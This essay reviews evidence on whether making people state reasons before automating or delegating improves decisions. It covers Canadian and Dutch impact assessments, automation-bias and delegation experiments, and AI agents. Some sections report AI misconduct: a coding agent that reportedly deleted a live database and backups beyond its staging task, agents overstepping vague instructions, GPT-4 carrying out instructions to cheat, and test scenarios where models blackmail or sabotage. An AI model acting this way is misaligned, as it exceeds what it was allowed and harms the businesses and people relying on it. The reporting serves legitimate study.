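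The benefits department's answer about trade-offs would fit almost any project: "No trade-offs. This model benefits client interest and support program objectives." The department gave the same paragraph, about reducing the backlog and freeing officers for critical tasks, in response to six different questions. Some were about the system's benefits and why the department preferred automation, while others were about effects on people's rights, equality and privacy. The paragraph is specific to this project but doesn't answer most of the questions. The department had only one system to explain, unlike an online platform with millions of decisions.

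The department didn't mention under trade-offs that closing claims without a full recalculation saves officers' time but risks underpaying some people. Elsewhere in the same assessment, it wrote that the model identifies claims with no change in benefits at a rate of 90%, and that the worst mistake would be to miss someone who was owed more. It had planned random manual checks to limit that risk, so it had evidently thought about the problem.

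The other two departments weren't much better on this question. Immigration officials named a real tension but didn't explain how they had resolved it, and the pay department wrote that it had "thoroughly analyzed" the trade-offs without naming any. All three said they had considered alternatives to automation, but the only one they described was carrying on as before. They could have discussed hiring more staff or simplifying the rules, just as the American road-safety agency could have discussed requiring airbags.

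The immigration department reported doing a formal analysis, so it may have a good comparison in its files. But it mentioned that analysis only for post-graduate work permits, and the assessment also covers a second tool for other permits.

### Whether the reasons affect the risk score

The questionnaire produces a risk score, which sets the system's impact level from 1 to 4. Higher levels bring stricter duties. None of the written answers in the three assessments affected the score, so "No trade-offs" counted the same as a careful analysis would have.

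Some of the tick boxes do add points to the risk score. Two of the departments got 2 points for answering that the service would be slow or inefficient without the system. Claiming a stronger need can therefore slightly raise the score, perhaps because the department would depend more on the software. In the current version, the whole project section, which also includes questions about public scrutiny and legal authority, accounts for at most 22 of 169 points.

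A few points can still change the requirements for a system that scores near a boundary. These departments seem to have used an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's tool, which had a maximum of 126 points. The benefits model scored 30 points, or 24%, which put it in Level 1. Three more points would have put it in Level 2, which starts at 26% and requires a peer review and a public notice about the system.

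The benefits department answered "No" to a question about whether its clients were particularly vulnerable. A "Yes" would have added 3 points, exactly enough to reach Level 2. The pay department answered "Yes" for federal employees with pay problems, and it's hard to see why people claiming unemployment benefits would be less vulnerable.

The current instructions also tell a department that doesn't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. On a question about risk, a department that hasn't investigated can therefore get the same score as one that investigated and found no problem.

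### Who checks the answers

If the written reasons don't affect the score, their influence depends on who reads them. For systems at Level 2 or above, the department must get a peer review and publish the review or a summary. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) describes this as a check on the integrity of the assessment's content, the technical soundness of the system, and ethical considerations. A reviewer could question the reasons for automating when checking the assessment's content, but the description doesn't specifically call for it. According to the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers can come from another government institution, a university, a civil society group or an outside company.

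The assessment with the most repetitive answers, the one for the benefits model, needed no peer review because the model was at Level 1. Even a published review isn't always informative. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for sorting overseas visa applications came out in January 2022 with a peer review from 2018. That review is older than the directive and, as the department acknowledges, doesn't cover everything the directive requires. The reviewers also couldn't have checked the assessment's answers, because officials wrote them years later.

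The Treasury Board Secretariat can also enforce the directive with measures ranging from extra training to financial penalties for individuals, but Bitar and colleagues reported that it had not yet taken any disciplinary action.

Compliance was poor at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself, and that National Defence had failed to complete one. There were five assessments by the third review. Bitar and colleagues attributed the low number to the pandemic, to departments not knowing about the directive, and to the directive covering only systems developed or bought after 1 April 2020.

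The number of published assessments then grew. The immigration department told Parliament that it alone had published seven by December 2023 (Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, *CIMM*, 2023). The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, counted 22 across the government in August 2024. Departments have since added more, including one for another tool for pay staff (Government of Canada, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), Compensation Virtual Assistant (CVA)*, 2026).

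Dividing 22 by the 300 projects wouldn't give a compliance rate, because the projects included unfinished ones and presumably some that made no decisions about clients. Calculating the rate would require a list of all the systems that should have had an assessment.

Benoit Deshaies, an official who co-wrote the third review, told the World Privacy Forum that the assessments had improved over five years but still varied in quality. Deshaies thought they tended to be stronger when departments worked with the Treasury Board team, which is optional. That's plausible, though departments that ask for help may also be the ones already taking the exercise more seriously.

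### A Dutch assessment based on discussion

The Dutch government has tried a more demanding approach, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), which Utrecht University developed for the interior ministry in 2021. People with legal, technical and ethical knowledge meet to weigh an algorithm's expected benefits against its effects on fundamental rights. The meetings take about five hours in total, usually over two or three days. In Utrecht's version, a moderator introduces the questions, and someone types the answers where everyone can see and correct them.

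*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15 pilots with organisations including the tax authority, several cities and the military police. Participants who had been sceptical said they were pleasantly surprised. They valued hearing how colleagues in other roles had made their choices, and some discussions led to conclusions they hadn't expected. When an outside developer attended, officials better understood how their own algorithm worked. One participant said the process had "brought things to light that an organisation needs to take action on".

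Another participant thought that written answers alone wouldn't fully capture the conversation. Like the experiments on software design, the pilots can't separate the effect of talking from that of writing, because every group did both.

Participants also found the process slow and some questions irrelevant. Many didn't know when an answer was good enough, and some hadn't decided beforehand why they were doing the assessment, who would receive the document, or whether it would inform a decision. Straatman and colleagues warn that organisations could treat the assessment as a "checkbox".

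The positive comments are weak evidence of how a compulsory rule would work. Straatman and colleagues point out that relying on organisations that had volunteered probably made the feedback more favourable and reduced the chance of testing a very controversial algorithm. Muis had also helped to create the assessment. The Utrecht team normally didn't see the completed documents, so the report shows what people said about the process but not how well they explained their reasons.

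The biggest problem was timing, because almost all the organisations chose an algorithm they had already built or were using. Completing the assessment that late often means discussing questions that the developers settled weeks or months earlier. But an outside developer complained that early in a project, teams may not know enough to answer properly. Canada's approach of completing the form twice is sensible because a team can give its reasons for automating before it knows the details of the software, then return to the questions about data and performance.

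According to NL Digital Government, the Dutch government updated the assessment in February 2026 to reflect practical experience and the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires a similar assessment of fundamental rights for high-risk AI, so more organisations will have to carry one out.

### Projects that leave no form

Neither the Canadian assessments and reviews nor the Dutch pilot report identifies a project that officials changed or dropped because of their answers. Straatman and colleagues come closest when they remark that some discussions revealed such serious ethical problems that the group had to take the case back to the people responsible. They don't report what those people decided.

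The questions may still have an effect that the published assessments don't show. Canada requires publication only for systems that are about to go into use, so a team that gives up during the design phase has nothing to publish. Similarly, doctors who decided against an antibiotic left no rationale. Suppose 40 teams propose a system, and ten drop the idea because they can't explain why a machine should do the job. The portal will show 30 assessments, just as it would if only 30 teams had proposed a system and the questions had changed nobody's mind. Some officials may also expect the questions and never propose a weak project.

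The published forms could make the rule look useless even if it were preventing many bad projects, or thorough when departments were only describing decisions they had already made. The government could learn more from the versions that teams complete at the start of the design phase. It could count how many of those projects never reached a second version, and check how the reasons changed in the ones that did. It would also have to ask teams why they stopped, since some projects will have ended because the money ran out or the software didn't work.

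## Experiments in which people hand tasks to machines

The published Canadian forms can't show how many projects officials dropped. In a laboratory, researchers can see every choice people make about a machine, including a decision not to use it. So far, they have mostly studied parts of a reason requirement separately, such as being held accountable for how one uses a machine, thinking before consulting it, or specifying what it should do.

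### Accountability and automation bias

Automation bias can be strong even when people know a machine makes mistakes. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a flight game in which 80 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges. Half had an automated aid that indicated when to press a button. They knew the aid was sometimes wrong and the gauges never were.

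At six of the 100 events in the game, the aid gave no warning. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students who had only the map and gauges. At six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the map or gauges, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Overall, the aid still raised the total number of correct responses from about 84 to 89.

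Students who thought the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring missed more events and followed more wrong recommendations. Making people answer for their performance might therefore help, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000. Students flew simulated flights, and some had to justify aspects of their performance. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) reports that the accountable students missed fewer events, followed fewer wrong recommendations and did better overall.

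Telling people to check seems to be less effective. In another of Skitka's experiments, with 144 students, half saw the word "Verify" with every recommendation, and some learned in training that they must check each one. Neither measure reduced errors. Students whose training explained automation bias followed about 2.6 of the six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed no fewer of the events that the aid failed to announce. A tick box saying "I have checked that this task is suitable for AI" is much more like the "Verify" prompt than like having to explain oneself to somebody.

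Professional pilots responded differently from the accountable students. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights with automated systems. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But when the researchers regrouped the pilots by how accountable they said they felt, those who felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation had double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes the same pattern among students as well as pilots.

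This second comparison can't show that feeling accountable made the pilots more careful, because the researchers controlled which pilots had to justify themselves but not which ones felt accountable. A conscientious pilot probably feels accountable and also checks the instruments, without either causing the other. Suppose half the pilots in each group are conscientious, feel accountable and make one error each, while the rest don't feel accountable and make three each. Both groups average two errors, so requiring justification has no effect, yet the pilots who feel accountable make a third as many errors as the others. Careful checking could also have made pilots feel readier to account for what they had done.

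The result doesn't show that accountability is useless for professionals, either. Pilots are responsible for people's lives every working day, so having to explain a simulated flight may not add much to their sense of responsibility. A manager who sends an AI agent to tidy up some files may start with a weaker one.

When the pilots described how they made their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" cues they had expected but that hadn't been there. An honest rationale written after the decision could include imaginary evidence in the same way.

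There is little other research on this. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two earlier experiments on accountability in people working with automation. One was the 2000 experiment with students. In the other, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss gave 52 students a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, except when they were held accountable.

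Wilkins then asked 40 people to play a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half of them expected an interview afterwards, and that half shared significantly more than the rest. The combined score of the person and the partner did not differ significantly between the groups, so accountability changed how people played without clearly making the team more productive. Wilkins had also told the other half that nobody was collecting data, so they may have played carelessly because they thought the game didn't count.

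The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and were less likely to correct its mistakes if doing so took extra effort. A form that makes employees justify rejecting an AI's work but lets them accept it with one click will therefore encourage automation bias. The antibiotic alert, by contrast, required extra effort for the choice that was usually wrong.

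### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

People may resist a machine's mistakes better if they think about the problem before seeing the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but contained fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but for a quarter of the meals it overlooked the ingredient that needed replacing.

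In some versions of the task, the advice appeared immediately. Three other versions were meant to make people think first. In one, people had to answer before seeing the advice and could then change their answer. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third, they had to click a button to request it. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

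| Result | No AI | Immediate advice | Versions meant to make people think |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The thinking versions reduced over-reliance, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong about only a quarter of the meals, so these figures imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. People seem to have become more sceptical of good advice as well as bad. On a stricter measure, which also required choosing the best replacement, the reduction in over-reliance was not statistically significant.

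Participants rated the thinking versions as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). Those who liked and trusted a system less also tended to do better when its advice was wrong, so a company shouldn't judge such a step by whether employees enjoy it. The benefits were uneven, and a rule that asks people to think may give the least help to the people who need it most. On the stricter measure, people who like demanding mental work improved from 2% to 11% correct when the AI was wrong, while the rest improved only from 3% to 6%, a gain that could easily be chance.

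The three thinking versions did about equally well, so answering first showed no sign of being better than waiting. Similarly, Liu's judges seemed to benefit as much from waiting a minute as from writing reasons.

The largest recent analysis, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compared giving people AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The analysis covered 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people, drawn from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It also usually did better than advice that came with an explanation.

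*Judge first, then ask*, an online training module, uses this result to recommend writing down your own answer before you look at the AI's. That may be good advice, but Berger and colleagues didn't test it. The ten datasets come from eight studies, and in five of those studies the people who received AI advice had already judged the same cases without it. The new procedure did better because it brought in a second person, not because the first person answered earlier.

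According to the analysis, a weakness of answering first is that people stick to their answers. When the AI disagreed with them, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. The table applies the estimated rates to 1,000 typical cases, with the person and the AI disagreeing in about 340.

| Type of disagreement | Cases | Correct if the first person decides after advice | Correct if a second person decides |
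| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI right, first person wrong | 210 | 71 | 149 |
| AI wrong, first person right | 130 | 104 | 61 |
| Total | 340 | 175 | 210 |

The second person gets 35 more of these cases right, a gain of 3.5 percentage points. The published estimate is slightly higher because it comes from a separate statistical model. The second person is worse at catching the AI's errors but has no earlier answer to defend, and the AI is usually right. However, a company needs a second person for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

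Whether stubbornness is a mistake depends on who is right more often. Berger and colleagues use this equation for the accuracy of a person who gets advice:

accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × (1 − f) + (1 − h) × a × g

Here h is the person's accuracy without help and a is the AI's accuracy. When the person and the AI disagree, g is the chance that the person adopts the AI's answer if it is right, and f is the chance if it is wrong. The equation assumes that the person's errors are independent of the AI's.

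If a person is right 70% of the time and an AI is right 80% of the time, the person's accuracy with advice depends on how often they switch to the AI's answer. Suppose they switch 34% of the time when they are wrong and the AI is right (g), and 20% of the time when they are right and the AI is wrong (f). Their accuracy with advice is then 75.4%. If writing down reasons for the first answer makes the person more attached to it, so that g and f both fall by 10 percentage points, they resist more bad advice, but their accuracy falls to 74.4%. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, the same drops would raise accuracy from 70.5% to 71.5%.

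These studies don't test whether written reasons have that effect, but it seems plausible because Tetlock's participants wrote more one-sidedly when they had taken a position and expected to defend it. A company that asks people for reasons before they see an AI's advice should at least check whether they still change their minds when the AI is right.

*Judge first, then ask* also describes a more direct test of the order, in which Agudo and colleagues had 150 people judge cases with a simulated AI. Those who judged each case before seeing the AI's advice were nearly twice as likely to be right when the AI was wrong, but those who saw the advice first did better when the AI was right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) finds that pathologists also seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was correct. Automation bias was fairly rare,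 at about 7%, and the AI improved their overall performance.

Answering first is difficult to apply to delegation, because someone who hands over a week's work can't do that work beforehand. The nearest equivalent may be to predict the result, for example by writing down roughly how many files an agent should delete. If the agent then proposes to delete ten times as many, the person delegating has a reason to stop and check.

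### Four ways to report a die roll

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied what happens when people hand a task to AI, rather than take advice and make the final decision themselves. Participants all saw the same ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported, so they had a reason to lie. Honest reports earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

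In the first experiment, Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 people to one of four ways of reporting:

| Way of reporting | What the participant did | Honest participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-report | Reported each roll personally | about 95% |
| Explicit rules | Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Example data | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train the machine | about 50% |
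| Goal dial | Chose one of seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Someone who cheats with the rules has to enter an instruction such as "if the roll is 1, report 6". With the dial, the same person can ask for profit without mentioning lying. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people don't have to see themselves as dishonest. But this doesn't explain the fall from 95% to 75%, which surprised the researchers, because the rules were explicit. Handing over the task seems to have encouraged some cheating even when people had to spell it out.

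In a second experiment with 801 people, those with access to a machine could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half delegated, whichever kind of instruction the machine accepted, and their honesty was much the same as in the first experiment. People apparently didn't delegate more often when the machine offered an easy way to cheat, but those who delegated took advantage of it.

The honesty rate for the dial needs careful interpretation because only one of its seven settings counted as honest. People turning it at random would have been "honest" 14% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. Some participants may have picked a middle setting because it looked like a sensible compromise. But random choices can't explain everything. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a third to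 a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as possible. Only a sixth would have done so if they had chosen at random among the six dishonest settings. The main results also held when Köbis and colleagues relabelled the dial and when they compared the numbers reported instead of counting honest people. The dial clearly led to more cheating, though the size of the gap partly depends on how the researchers divided up the choices.

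Most people now instruct AI agents in ordinary language. Köbis and colleagues tested this in a third experiment, in which 390 people wrote instructions for an AI and for a human. By the writers' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, similar to the result for explicit rules and far below the result for the dial. Writers did not ask the AI to cheat significantly more than the human. In a later experiment about declaring income for tax, the difference was significant but small. Writers wanted the AI to declare 82.9% of their income and the human to declare 85.0%.

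The difference in obedience was larger. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 carried out 93% of the instructions to cheat fully, while human agents carried out 42%, even though the humans could earn a bonus for complying. Newer models have replaced all those in the experiments, so the exact rates may no longer apply. The most effective safeguard was a sentence at the end of the user's instructions that explicitly banned misreporting. A human assistant may refuse a bad instruction or ask what the boss means, so someone who delegates to a machine may lose a check they never had to think about.

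These experiments support making people give explicit instructions, but they don't show whether stating reasons helps. Participants specified what the machine should do and didn't have to say why before they chose. The researchers asked them to explain their choice about delegating only at the end, when the answer could no longer affect it.

Writing a rationale could be as comfortable as setting the dial. Someone can truthfully write "I want to earn more" as a reason for choosing maximum profit without facing the fact that the machine will have to lie. A question about conduct is harder to avoid. For example, a form could ask a manager what the agent should do if it can reach the savings target only by deleting a backup. Like the participants who wrote rules, the manager would then have to explicitly forbid or authorise the deletion.

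### Reasons that suit the person delegating

When a manager writes that an AI will do a job better, that belief may have led to the decision to delegate or may be an excuse for it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) finds that people who believed more strongly in an AI's accuracy were substantially more likely to hand decisions to it. This correlation could arise because people delegate when they expect the machine to be right, or because people who would rather not do a task have a motive to believe that the machine is good at it.

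As participants in that study saw more of the AI's work, they revised their opinion of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence justified. A manager could therefore sincerely describe an agent as reliable for some time after it had started making mistakes.

In a further experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants chose an agent after seeing how each candidate had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A participant who had to justify that choice could truthfully write that the agent "gets the best results". That reason would be self-serving, but a supervisor who read only the rationale would have no cause for concern.

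People may be especially likely to rationalize when they delegate moral decisions. A manager who dreads choosing which employee to dismiss has a strong motive to think that an AI would choose more fairly. If the manager has to explain on a form why the AI should decide, "it will be fairer" is an attractive answer because it makes avoiding an unpleasant task look principled. Someone reading the form can check a claim about accuracy against the AI's past work, but a claim about fairness is much harder to check. The reader could instead ask whether the manager would still want to delegate if the decision were easy and pleasant.

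### The experiment that is still missing

A direct test would randomly assign some people to write down their reasons before deciding whether to delegate to an AI, then compare the quality of their decisions with that of people who weren't asked to. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind, although a more thorough search might find one.

Recent studies of delegation mostly examine what people are willing to hand over. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants read messages from five friends and chose whether to write each reply themselves or let one of three AI advisors draft it. They could edit the draft before sending it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveys people on how far they would trust an AI agent, a human worker or a team of both with various tasks, and on whether automation would make an activity less fulfilling. Expecting an activity to become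 less fulfilling is a good reason not to delegate it, but a form about costs and efficiency would probably not capture that reason.

The die-roll task would be easy to adapt. Before touching the dial, one group could write down why they wanted a particular setting, and another could write down what they expected the machine to report if the roll was a 1. A third group could spend the same time writing about something irrelevant, to measure the effect of delay and effort. Some people in each group could also be told that they would have to explain themselves to a reader whose views they didn't know, which is one of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for careful thought. If honesty improved only in the group that predicted the machine's report, a company would do better to ask for explicit instructions than for reasons.

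The researchers would still learn little from that experiment about whether people delegate the right tasks, because cheating on a die roll is always wrong. They would also need to include some tasks that the AI does better than the participant and some that it does worse. Otherwise, a form tedious enough to stop people delegating anything would get a perfect score.

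## Telling an AI agent the purpose of a task

When a manager writes down why they want something done, the AI agent doing the work can read the reason too. Unlike a supervisor or a later engineer, the agent may act on it within seconds, before anyone else has read it. A stated purpose could therefore improve the work even if writing it didn't make the manager think any harder.

### When an agent defeats the purpose of its task

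People who give an agent an objective almost always leave out things they consider obvious. Someone who asks an agent to cut the storage bill doesn't add that the company must still be able to recover its data. The omission is harmless if the agent does the job roughly as the person imagined.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 accident at PocketOS, whose software car-rental businesses rely on. A coding agent was reportedly working on a task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used to test changes. The instruction did not confine the agent to that copy, and it acted on the live system, deleting the company's main database and its backups and disrupting the rental businesses.

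Companies keep a staging environment so that experiments can't hurt customers. Even if the agent had completed its task there perfectly, deleting a live database would have defeated that purpose. It's unclear whether telling the agent the purpose would have prevented the accident. "Customers must not notice this work" might have made it stop before deleting the database, but not if it had mistaken the database for a test copy.

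### Errors in the objectives people write

This problem is older than agents that take instructions in English. Engineers have long trained agents with a reward function, a formula that scores the agent's actions. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so the agent also learns any mistakes in the formula.

Experts mostly write reward formulas by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten publications on training self-driving cars. All eight teams that explained how they designed their rewards had adjusted the formula repeatedly until the car drove acceptably. Only one of the ten publications fully specified the problem the agent had to solve. The paper encourages researchers to write out the whole specification, partly because doing so might give them new insights. People hope that requiring reasons before delegating will have the same benefit,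 but the paper didn't test that idea either.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), cited in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), Booth, Knox and colleagues identified two faults in this practice. One is overfitting, in which experts tune the formula to work with the learning method they are using, so a different method might earn a high score by doing something nobody wanted. The other is an invalid specification, in which the formula doesn't correctly describe the task. An expert who only checks whether the current agent behaves well may not notice either fault.

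In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that agents should treat a reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. Suppose a manager wrote "lower the bill" while looking at a folder of duplicate files. Every way of lowering the bill in that folder was harmless, so the instruction is poor evidence about what to do with a backup elsewhere. An agent that reasons this way would leave the backup alone or ask. A stated purpose would give it more evidence.

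### Vague instructions to coding agents

Ji and colleagues measured what coding agents do when an instruction leaves something out. They built 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches (separate lines of work on a program) or restarting a service, and wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the intended action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained area or a shared system. The rest of the task stayed the same. The agents worked without asking for permission at each step.

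A run counted as safe only if the agent performed the intended action on the right object and did nothing else. The table covers the runs in which the agents acted. An agent could make both kinds of error in the same run.

| Instruction | Safe | Wrong object | Went too far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object fully identified | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Object very unclear | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
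| Action fully stated | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Action very unclear | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Mistake would stay contained | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Mistake would spread | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

Across the five combinations of model and software that Ji and colleagues tested, agents overstepped in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted, or 27% to 46% of all runs. They were almost as likely to act when a mistake would spread as when it wouldn't (64.0% compared with 65.5%).

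Identifying the object made by far the biggest difference. If several things fit the description, an agent told to delete "the old one" usually picked a plausible candidate and deleted it. Stating the purpose would help only if it ruled out some of the candidates. An agent could rule some out if told "We are clearing out last month's failed tests", but not if told "we want to save money".

These rates don't predict how often agents cause accidents at work. Ji and colleagues generated most of the vague instructions by swapping phrases in a clear one, so the study shows the effects of vagueness but not how vague people's instructions usually are. Four of the five combinations also used small models, and stronger ones may do better. Most importantly, none of the 32 versions was designed to test the effect of saying why the user wanted the task done.

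### How armies state the purpose of an order

Armies have long given subordinates the reasons for their orders, because a plan often stops making sense once the fighting starts. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, describes a commander's intent as the simplest account of what must be done and why. In its example, soldiers must take a hill to cover a unit below. If they can't take the hill, they can look for another way to cover the unit. Soldiers who know only the order may keep attacking the hill after the unit has moved on.

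The Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke made the same argument in the 19th century (Stewart, 2009, *Mission Command*). He thought subordinates had to know the purpose of an order so that they could pursue it even when conditions forced them to depart from its instructions.

Commanders often leave out the purpose of a mission. The psychologist Gary Klein analysed 35 statements of intent that American officers had written during field exercises. Only eight gave the higher-level goals behind the mission, while the plan took up more than a third of the text. Klein suspected that the exercise was partly to blame, because it didn't simulate the higher headquarters whose goals the officers would have passed on. Stewart suggests instead that American commanders tend to prescribe the plan closely, and soldiers with little freedom need less context. When an Australian researcher asked 76 officers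 to rate the eight parts of a statement of intent, purpose came third. People may consider a purpose important and still forget to write it down, though these studies covered different armies and used different methods.

### Whether subordinates understood the intent

Shattuck's *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* describes a test of whether subordinates understand a commander's stated intent. Four US Army battalion commanders each wrote orders for a defensive battle, including a statement of intent, and gave them to four company commanders. The company commanders spent a week planning, then received two reports of unexpected developments. In one, the enemy had blocked the company's mission, but the company could still serve the battalion's larger goal. In the other, the company had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next.

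The battalion commanders said how they expected each subordinate to respond, then compared this with the actual response. They saw a match in 17 of the 32 comparisons (16 company commanders with two reports each), or 53%. The researchers rejected six of these. In three, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the expected decision by accident. In the other three, the decision was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches, or 34% of all comparisons.

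Stewart objects that this standard is too strict. Commanders state their intent to let subordinates find their own solutions, so a response can differ from what the commander expected and still serve the goal. Counting the three decisions along the right lines as successes raises the total to 14 out of 32, or 44%. Some of the 15 responses that the battalion commanders rejected may also have fit their intent, since Shattuck asked them whether the responses matched, not whether they were acceptable. The true rate of understanding could therefore be well above 34%.

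Even a rate of 60% or 70% would be disappointing for trained officers with a week to study the order. The company commanders whose responses matched had referred to the statement of intent. The others generally hadn't, so some failures came from not using the purpose rather than misunderstanding it. How long they had worked for their battalion commander, from one week to 21 months, made no apparent difference.

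Shattuck also points out that subordinates need these statements only when the plan fails, and then have to apply them to circumstances the writer didn't foresee. A manager who writes a purpose for an AI agent faces the same difficulty. A successful result won't show that the agent understood the purpose, because it could also succeed by accident, as three of the officers did when they made the expected decision.

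The study suggests that subordinates often fail to act on a stated purpose. It had no comparison group without a stated purpose, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

### Adding a purpose to an agent's instructions

A well-controlled test would give an agent the same instruction many times, with and without a stated purpose, on tasks where the obvious method sometimes fails. It would also need a version that replaces the purpose with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

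The closest attempt comes from a software company. Inferal's *Why AI Agents Ignore Your Instructions* describes a test in which Claude, a model made by the company Anthropic, had to save changes to a program while following house rules. The rules covered the format of the accompanying message, the use of the company's own commands instead of the standard ones, and fixing only one problem at a time. Inferal tried several ways of presenting these rules, with nine or ten runs for each:

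| Version of the instructions | Message began in the right format | Used the company's commands | One problem at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary file | 30% | 20% | 100% |
| Explained why each rule matters | 78% | 11% | 67% |
| Repeated each rule three times | 70% | 0% | 80% |
| Gave only three rules | 100% | 22% | 44% |

Explanations seem to have helped with the format and hurt with everything else, but the samples are tiny. The figure for the company's commands fell from two runs out of ten to one out of nine. The figure for the format rose from three out of ten to seven out of nine, which falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Repeating the rules without reasons worked nearly as well for the format, so extra emphasis could explain the gain. Inferal advises against explaining rules at length because it didn't improve compliance, but its own table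 shows that compliance with the format rule more than doubled.

The blog post *anthropic almost zeroed out agentic misalignment in claude* (stas-in-ops, 2026) describes a simpler comparison. Models received a rule about turning off coloured text, either alone or with the explanation that colour codes waste tokens, the units of text a model processes. The blogger says that models failed to follow the rule in a few percent of cases without the explanation and in one or two percent with it. This is the right kind of comparison, but the post gives only rough figures and the difference is small in absolute terms.

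Testing whether an agent benefits from being told a task's purpose requires a comparison with an irrelevant version. Zhang et al. (2026) collected 679 files of rules for coding agents from GitHub and ran agents more than 5,000 times. Random rules improved performance on a selected set of programming tasks by 13.8 percentage points, as much as rules chosen by experts. If any additional text can help that much, an agent that does better when told the purpose may not be using the purpose at all.

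### Training models on explained principles

There is more evidence about giving models reasons during training, but it concerns a different question. A developer can train a model on thousands of explained examples, far more than the one sentence a manager can add to an instruction.

The strongest result in favour of giving reasons comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested a model in fictional scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its values and explained why it was resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

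The model did about as well after training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. These conversations were quite unlike the test, so the model had probably learned something more general than how to pass it. Much of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's principles more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

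However, the researchers produced the explained examples by giving the AI extra instructions, and the rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways at once. The results are therefore clearer evidence for training on thoughtful answers than for adding reasons to otherwise identical ones.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tried to isolate the effect with a deliberately trivial habit. They trained a small model to put its answers to maths questions in a box, and then asked it questions on other subjects. After training on examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of the answers. When each example began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure was 94.5%.

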